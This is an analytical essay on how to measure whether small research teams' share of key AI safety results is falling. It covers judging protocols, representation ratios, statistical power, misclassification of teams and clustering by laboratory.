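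Questions about authors best separated highly cited papers from the rest. Shen and colleagues link this to the Matthew effect, in which researchers receive more attention because they are already well known. People write more about a famous author's paper, so it appears more often in training data and models memorize it better. A measure based on what models have memorized is therefore biased toward famous authors. A model could retain almost nothing about a two-person forum post that changed how a few researchers work, even though it would retain a lot about a large company's announcement.

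### Whether early judges miss unusual work

Recording judgements early avoids hindsight bias but may introduce another bias. Early judges rely on what they can recognise, such as a familiar problem, a standard method or a clear improvement on a benchmark. Work that proposes a new concept may look confused until someone shows how it is useful. If small teams do more of this work, early judgements will undercount their key results.

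Some of the machine results suggest the same bias. When Li and Jacobson used their system to choose among AI-generated research ideas, a separate language model rated the chosen ideas 0.82 points higher for significance, on a 10-point scale, than ideas produced without selection, but rated the two groups almost the same for novelty. In Mao's test, the language model working alone was best at finding popular topics and poor at finding specific problems. These results don't show that human experts share the bias, but a study should plan for that possibility.

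Late judgements can't simply replace early ones, because hindsight and fame can bias them. The attention a question gets also depends on circumstances. Mao gives the example of a question about the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1 that nobody could study until a new space telescope was working. If the telescope had been five years late, it would have seemed that nobody cared about the question, even though it was a good one.

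A study can collect both early and later judgements and compare them. For example, judges could rank each year's work early in the following year, then again three and six years later.

| Year of the work | Small-team share, first judgement | Three years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 46% | 50% |
| 2030 | 34% | 40% | due in 2037 |
| 2033 | 28% | due in 2037 | due in 2040 |

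In both of the periods that can be checked, the small-team share of key results is 6 percentage points higher three years after the first judgement. This would happen if early judges undercounted small teams. Because the undercount lowers each of the first judgements by about the same amount, the fall from 40 to 28 percent is still evidence of a decline.

Using the latest judgement for each year's work gives 50, 40 and 28 percent, a fall of 22 points. Ten of those points come from comparing mature judgements with new ones, so judgements should be compared only at the same age.

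The undercount might also grow if judges rely more on familiar names and topics as the field expands. The first judgements would then show a decline in the small-team share that shrank or disappeared in the judgements made three years later. But we can't tell from a gap between early and late judgements which is closer to the truth. Early judges can help by writing down what would have to happen for a result to prove important, so later judges can check whether it did.

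### A protocol for yearly judgements

The following procedure would give AI safety a dated record. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Nomination.** Each January, 30 researchers nominate papers and posts from the previous year, leaving out their own and those of close colleagues. Half of the places go to people who do conceptual work and half to people who do experiments. With each nomination comes one prediction that could turn out false, such as "this method will still work on models ten times as large". The organisers keep the 40 works with the most nominations and add 20 chosen at random from a fixed corpus, so that the judges also see work nobody thought to nominate.

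2. **Hidden authorship.** A writer who isn't on the panel summarises each work in about 150 words that don't reveal who, or how many people, wrote it. Judges mark any work they recognise.

3. **Pairwise ranking.** Each judge makes 30 choices between two summaries, which should take about an hour. That gives 900 choices, and each of the 60 works appears in 30 of them. The organisers combine the choices with the Bradley–Terry model and count the top 12 works as key results.

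4. **Storage.** The organisers publish the summaries, choices and predictions, together with the author thresholds they will use for small teams. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the files, which would reveal any later change.

5. **Repeat judgements.** After three and six years, a panel of 15 original judges and 15 new ones ranks the same summaries. Judges can nominate works that the first panel missed. The organisers report the small-team share both with and without these additions, because late nominations would otherwise make the two lists hard to compare.

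Before the first full round, the organisers should test whether judges agree. Two people who independently labelled 90 of Mao's questions had an agreement score of only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two advanced language models scored 0.60 with each other but no more than 0.21 with either person, so agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between experts.

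The organisers could also have a language model rank the same pairs and keep its results separate. They should choose a model whose weights they can store and run again, since a newer model in 2030 would have been trained on text about what happened after 2027.

If the first panel met in January 2027 to judge the work of 2026, it would repeat its judgements in 2030 and 2033. A partial start could be made sooner with older reviews. The outputs listed in the 2023 edition of the *Shallow review* are already three years old, so a panel could rank them now and again in 2029. Their inclusion in the list would have to serve as the first judgement. It is less informative than a ranking, but it was made before anyone knew what would become of them.

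## What a declining share would mean and how much data would show it

Whether key results are chosen by citations, experts or a yearly panel, the small-team share can eventually be tracked over time. That share may fall because small teams have lost an advantage, but it can also fall when they haven't. With only a few dozen key results, chance alone can move the share by 10 percentage points.

### What the share, the count and the ratio test

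The representation ratio is the small-team share of key results divided by *P*, the small-team share of all papers. When it is above 1, a small-team paper is more likely than the average paper to be a key result. In the invented figures below, a field grows tenfold.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Small-team papers | 60 | 300 |
| All key results | 10 | 20 |
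| Small-team key results | 6 | 6 |
| Small-team share of key results | 60% | 30% |
| Representation ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Key results per 100 small-team papers | 10 | 2 |
| Key results per 100 large-team papers | 10 | 2 |

The share halves, but small teams produce six key results in both periods and the ratio stays at 1. The share falls because the number of large-team papers grows from 40 to 700, while the number of small-team papers grows only from 60 to 300.

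In this example, the count shows that small teams still produce important work, while the declining share shows that the field now depends less on them. The belief that small teams do best in a young area and later lose their advantage is mainly about the ratio, which should start above 1 and then fall. Small teams never had that advantage in this example.

The number of key results per 100 papers is less useful for tracking change over time, because it depends on how a study picks key results. The overall rate stays at 10 per 100 if a study takes the most-cited tenth of papers, but it falls as the field grows if a panel names 20 results every year. The ratio avoids this problem by comparing small teams with the whole field under the same rule.

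But the ratio can't exceed 1/*P*, so it can change with *P* even when small teams' advantage stays the same. Suppose a small-team paper is always twice as likely as a large-team paper to be a key result. When small teams write 80 percent of all papers, they produce 89 percent of the key results, a ratio of 1.11. When they write 30 percent, they produce 46 percent of the key results, and the ratio rises to 1.54. A study should therefore also divide the key-result rate of small-team papers by the rate of large-team papers, which gives 2 in both cases.

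The choice of comparison papers matters too. According to *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025), the average team behind a Nobel-winning paper grew from 1.5 authors in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016. Teams grew throughout science in the same years, so this growth alone doesn't show that small teams became less likely to win.

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* compared prize-winning papers with others from the same decade and broad area, and found that the winning teams were much larger on average. Li, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific elite revisited*, instead compared winning papers with those the same laureates published immediately before and after. The share with fewer than three authors was 61.4 percent for the winning papers and 53.3 percent for the neighbouring papers, a representation ratio of 1.15. Prize-winning teams therefore look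 large or small depending on which papers they are compared with.

Li and colleagues also looked at each laureate's most-cited paper other than the prize-winning ones. The difference shrank to 60.2 percent versus 56.2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The small-team advantage may therefore have more to do with the prize, which at most three people can share, than with important work in general. A safety study should take its comparison papers from the same research area and years as its key results.

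### Changes in the mix of research areas

A change in the mix of research areas, like a change in the mix of conceptual and experimental papers, can lower the total small-team share even if the share within each area stays the same. If small teams always produce 30 percent of the key results in one area and 70 percent in another, their total share falls from 50 to 38 percent when the first area grows from half of all key results to four-fifths.

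A changing mix of research areas can also hide a real decline. If the small-team shares in the two areas dropped to 20 and 60 percent while the first area shrank from half of the key results to a quarter, the overall share would still be 50 percent.

Maganur and Kejriwal counted an average of 6.0 authors on AI preprints in computational linguistics and 5.0 in machine learning. So if safety researchers moved from general machine learning to language models, their average team could grow even if team sizes within each area stayed the same.

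Weighting each area's later small-team share by that area's earlier fraction of key results removes the effect of a changing mix of areas. In the example where the overall share fell to 38 percent, this gives 50 percent again, so the change in mix accounts for the whole fall.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) made a similar correction in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, a study of 47,959 papers from six fields. They tested whether papers covered a narrower range of topics merely because teams had grown. In engineering, their measure of topic range fell by 0.059 between 2010–2014 and 2023–2025, but by only 0.037 when they gave the later papers the earlier mix of team sizes. The change in team sizes therefore accounted for about 38 percent of the narrowing.

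This correction can't give a weight to an area that didn't exist in the earlier period. A study should report new areas separately.

### Comparing areas at the same age or size

Comparing areas within the same calendar year can give the wrong answer about whether the small-team share falls more in areas with agreed methods. The invented shares below are for two areas that began six years apart.

| | First three years | Years seven to nine |
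|---|---|---|
| Area that began in 2012 | 70% (2012–2014) | 50% (2018–2020) |
| Area that began in 2018 | 60% (2018–2020) | 40% (2024–2026) |

The older area had a higher small-team share than the younger area at the same age, both in the first three years and in years seven to nine. Comparing the two areas in 2018–2020 makes the older one look better suited to large teams, because its small-team share is lower in that period.

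The remaining 10-point gap could come from a lasting difference between the areas or from the six years between them. Nee and colleagues estimate that team size rose by 37 percent across their six fields from 2010 to 2022, and such growth would lower small teams' share of key results in the newer area. The representation ratio removes much of this effect, because small teams' share of all papers would also fall.

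Age in years can mislead if one area grows much faster than another. Singh and colleagues solved this by using each field's rise-and-fall curve to rescale time:

*t*′ = (*t* − *α*) / *β*

Here *t* is the time since the field's first paper, *α* is the time when its share of all papers peaked, and *β* measures how drawn out the rise and fall were. Every field peaks at *t*′ = 0, whether it took five or twenty years to get there.

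The method works only for fields that have already peaked. Singh and colleagues required at least ten years of activity and a peak at least three years from either end of the data. They also excluded fields with several peaks, which left 72 of 175 fields. AI safety is far from meeting these requirements. The conference corpus has 9 safety papers from 2019, 101 from 2023, and 999 from the first two of 2026's three conferences.

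A simpler method is to compare areas after they have produced the same number of papers. This also fits the hypothesis better, because the hypothesis is about growth. Scalable oversight has 164 papers in the conference corpus, so a researcher could compare its first 150 with the first 150 on interpretability. But if the most-cited tenth count as key results, each group would have only 15 key results.

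### How many key results a study needs

Samples of 15 are very noisy. If small teams produced half of all key results, about 30 percent of such samples would contain either five or fewer small-team results or ten or more.

The usual test compares the difference between two periods with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. With *n* key results in each period and true small-team shares of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error is

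*SE* = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}

Researchers normally call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. A study's power is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size.

If the small-team share fell from 50 to 30 percent, with 100 key results in each period, the standard error would be 6.8 points. The expected difference of 20 points would be 2.95 standard errors, which is above the cut-off, and the study would detect the fall about 84 percent of the time. If the share fell from 50 to 40 percent, the expected difference would be only 1.43 standard errors, and the study would detect the fall about 30 percent of the time.

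Researchers often aim for 80 percent power. The number of key results needed in each period is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent requires 91 key results per period, and detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent requires about 385. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculations, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* give a slightly different formula, which pools the two shares when setting the cut-off. This formula gives almost the same answers, with 83 and 29 percent power and 388 key results.

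These numbers are large for AI safety. The table applies the first formula to three possible sets of key results: the 200 papers in *What holds AI safety together?*, the most-cited tenth of the conference corpus, and the 12 results that a yearly panel names.

| Key results | Number in each period | Power, fall from 50% to 30% | Power, fall from 50% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200-paper list, split in half | 100 and 100 | 84% | 30% |
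| Top tenth of conference papers, 2019–2024 and 2025–2026 | 58 and 174 | 77% | 26% |
| Yearly panel, two periods of three years | 36 and 36 | 42% | 14% |

All three would probably miss a fall of 10 points. The yearly panel would need periods of about eight years to detect a fall of 20 points reliably, and periods of 32 years for a fall of 10. It could get more information from the same judgements by using the ranks of all 60 works instead of only the top 12. That would test whether small-team work tends to rank above large-team work, which is closer to the ratio than to the share.

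Low power affects significant findings as well as null ones. With 100 key results per period, an observed fall in the small-team share must be at least about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true fall is 10 points, a study that finds a significant fall will always overstate it.

A study that finds no significant change hasn't shown that the share was stable. If small teams produced 50 of 100 key results in one period and 45 of 100 in the next, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 9. To show stability, a researcher has to state the largest change that would be negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

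Nee and colleagues set limits of ±0.05 for a negligible change in the range of topics in researchers' earlier work. Their estimated change was 0.019, with a 90 percent interval from −0.0035 to 0.0416, which is within those limits. Ruling out a 10-percentage-point change in a small-team share of 50 percent, with 80 percent power, would take about 430 key results per period.

### Errors in classifying teams

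Errors in the author data make a decline harder to see. If a study wrongly classifies 10 percent of small teams as large and 10 percent of large teams as small, a true share of *p* appears as

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

A true share of 50 percent still appears as 50 percent, but a true share of 30 percent appears as 34 percent, so a 20-point fall looks like a 16-point fall. With 100 key results per period, the study's power to detect the fall drops from 84 to 64 percent. The study needs 146 key results per period instead of 91.

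The same thing happens in medical trials. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that errors in a yes-or-no outcome bias the difference between two groups toward zero if the errors are equally common in both groups and independent of other errors. A researcher who knows the error rate from a hand-checked sample can reverse the formula, and (34 − 10) / 80 gives 30 percent again. This corrects the estimated size of the fall but does not recover the lost precision.

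Unequal errors are more dangerous because they can make the estimate too high or too low. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated records that correctly identified 97.5 percent of cases in vaccinated people and 92.5 percent in unvaccinated people. The estimated odds ratio was typically 1.09 times the true one, and 0.96 times when the two percentages were swapped.

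A study of the small-team share compares two time periods. If a catalogue starts wrongly listing people from the acknowledgements as authors in the later period, 15 percent of small-team papers might be counted as large-team papers. The share would then appear to fall from 40 percent to 34 percent, even though the true share stayed at 40.

Maganur and Kejriwal encountered an extreme case of changing data quality. They measured how often AI preprints combined university and company authors, relative to what random pairing of authors would produce. The monthly figure was usually between 0.23 and 0.37, but in December 2025 it was 0.006. They left that month out of the trend because its data were incomplete. A smaller gap in the data might have been mistaken for a real change.

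### Papers from the same laboratory

The power calculations assume that 100 key results are independent, but papers from one laboratory share staff, budgets and conventions for listing authors. If a laboratory starts naming a whole department on its papers, ten results can change from small-team to large-team at once.

Statisticians call this clustering. A standard correction divides the number of results by

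1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of results per laboratory and *ρ* is a measure of how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different laboratories) to 1 (identical). With five results from each of 20 laboratories and an invented *ρ* of 0.3, the divisor is 2.2. The 100 results then carry as much information as about 45 independent ones. The power to detect a fall from 50 to 30 percent drops from 84 to 51 percent.

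AI safety papers are likely to cluster by organization. The conference corpus includes 107 papers with authors from Google DeepMind, 74 with authors from OpenAI and 51 with authors from Anthropic. *What holds AI safety together?* found that the best-connected authors often had several affiliations. Their papers therefore belong to more than one cluster.

To allow for this, a researcher can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole laboratories instead of single papers. The researcher can also leave out each of the largest laboratories in turn and see whether the decline remains.

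Allowing for similarities between papers from the same field and year can change a study's conclusion. Nee and colleagues found that the references in scientific papers had come to cover a slightly wider range of topics. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real trend, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.112 once they allowed for these similarities.

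### Choosing the analysis in advance

A researcher who tries four team-size thresholds with five measures of importance runs 20 tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In practice the tests overlap, so the chance is lower but still well above 5 percent. Even an honest researcher can end up reporting a false alarm, because it is easy to find good reasons for a threshold after seeing that it gives a clear result.

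Preregistration guards against choosing an analysis to fit the results, because the researcher deposits a dated plan before seeing them. For the small-team share, the plan should name the corpus, the periods, the threshold, the rule for choosing key results and the main test.

A study that needs several main tests can correct for their number. Nee and colleagues chose six and used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on. The fourth smallest rose from 0.165 to 0.494. They chose the tests after assembling the data but before estimating their main models, which gives less protection than a plan written before anyone has the data.

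Even a researcher who preregisters a plan today may have a good idea which threshold favours the hypothesis, because the author lists and citation counts of famous safety papers are public. Applying the plan only to future papers avoids this problem.

### Two small samples from AI safety

No published study appears to have measured the small-team share of key AI safety results directly. The closest work compares organisations or countries, or maps who writes papers with whom. Two related measurements show how much a small sample can establish.

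Safety papers in the conference corpus were checked for links to any of a list of dedicated safety organisations, programmes and funders. The 95 percent intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula.

| Year | Papers with a link | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 27% to 81% |
| 2026 | 150 of 954 | 16% | 14% to 18% |

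The fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the true share in 2019 had been 16 percent, there would have been only about a 0.7 percent chance that five or more of that year's nine papers had a link. But the fall could be anywhere from about 11 to 65 points. One more paper with a link in 2019 would have raised that year's share by 11 points.

Missing data don't explain the fall either. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and they couldn't retrieve 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026. If all 45 had links, the share for 2026 would be only 19.5 percent.

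The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell by more than two-thirds because most of the field's growth came from researchers outside these organisations. The figures concern organisations rather than team size, so a two-person fellowship project and a 51-author company paper could both have a link. They also don't show which papers were important, so they can't provide a representation ratio.

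The ranking of organisations also depends on how papers are assigned to them. When the compilers counted only the organisation that led each paper, the MATS fellowship came first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind came third with 42. When they counted every author's affiliation, Google DeepMind came first with 107.

The other sample is smaller still. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent verification in ten alignment papers. None cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. When a count is zero, the upper end of Wilson's interval is

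1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²)

which is 27.8 percent for ten papers. Independent verification could therefore be present in about a quarter of such papers, but it is very unlikely to be present in half. Navaie has preregistered a full study of at least 30 papers, with two people coding each one. If it found no verification in 30 papers, the upper limit would drop to 11.4 percent.

One person coded the ten papers, and Navaie treats the results as indicative. The test also covers only what each paper cites, so it would miss a replication that another team published later. A lack of checking still matters for the small-team share because some key results may turn out to be wrong, and removing them would change the share if errors were more common in one kind of team.

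The pilot also shows a clear mix effect. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial tests, which are the subject of those areas. None of the six papers on interpretability or training with human feedback reported any. The overall figure of 40 percent therefore depends entirely on how many papers came from each area. It would have been 50 percent with an equal number from all four areas.

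### Other causes of a real decline

Even if a large, preregistered study found that both the share and the ratio had fallen, better coordination in large teams would be only one possible reason.

Experiments may have become more expensive. If a key result now takes a large computing cluster, small teams will produce fewer of them even if they are as good as ever at finding new ideas. Maganur and Kejriwal suspect that unequal access to computing helps explain why university and company researchers so rarely publish together, though they didn't measure computing. Cost can't explain all the growth in teamwork, because teamwork also grew in subjects that need little equipment. Teams wrote 17.5 percent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000.

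Cheap experiments in an area with agreed methods can help show whether small teams are losing share because of cost or because large teams can divide the work. Small teams should lose ground in these experiments if the cause is division of work, but not if it is cost. Conceptual work is a worse test because small teams should keep their share of it under either explanation. Funders need to know which explanation is right because they could give small teams more computing time but could not easily give them the advantages of a large staff.

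Companies may also have hired the people who used to lead small teams. For example, small teams might produce 10 of the 20 key results in a year, and the leaders of four of those teams might then join companies where their papers have 20 authors. If they keep producing equally important work, the small-team share falls from 50 to 30 percent, even though nobody has become better or worse at research. Strauss and colleagues found that influential safety research is concentrated in a few companies, which is consistent with this explanation.

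In AI research as a whole, however, companies haven't increased their share of papers. In Maganur and Kejriwal's collection of preprints, papers with only company authors made up 5.8 percent in both 2021 and 2025. Teams grew in every group.

| Authors' employers | Average authors, 2021 | Average authors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 3.84 | 4.77 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 |
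| Unknown | 4.22 | 5.42 |
| All papers | 4.38 | 5.55 |

If the 2025 papers had come from the same mix of groups as in 2021, their average would have been about 5.60, almost the same as the actual one. A shift of papers toward companies therefore explains none of the overall growth. However, 37 percent of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation, and hiring could still matter for key results even if it doesn't for ordinary papers. Following individual researchers before and after they changed employers would test the effect of hiring more directly.

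A declining share could also reflect a change in authorship customs. A paper by four researchers and three engineers might once have listed only the researchers as authors and thanked the engineers in the acknowledgements. If all seven are now listed, the same group counts as a large team at a threshold of five. If this explains the decline, acknowledgements should get shorter as author lists get longer, and the small-team share should not decline when only core contributors are counted. The representation ratio should also change little if the new custom applies equally to key results and other papers.

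But researchers may handle authorship differently on their most important papers. Li and colleagues found that Nobel laureates were the first author on 45.0 percent of their prize-winning papers but only 30.6 percent of their other joint papers. They note that this fits the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's argument that future laureates took special care to make their own part in their best work clear. If leading safety researchers do the same, author lists on key results may be short partly because those researchers want clear credit.

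AI assistants could hide a decline from any of these causes by reducing the number of human authors. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, other things being equal, a paper with the highest possible score for AI-assisted writing would have 21.3 percent fewer authors than one with the lowest. This is a correlation, so the assistance may not have caused the difference. But solo papers are also becoming more common again, so researchers who find a steady small-team share after 2022 should check whether projects of the same scale now list fewer people.
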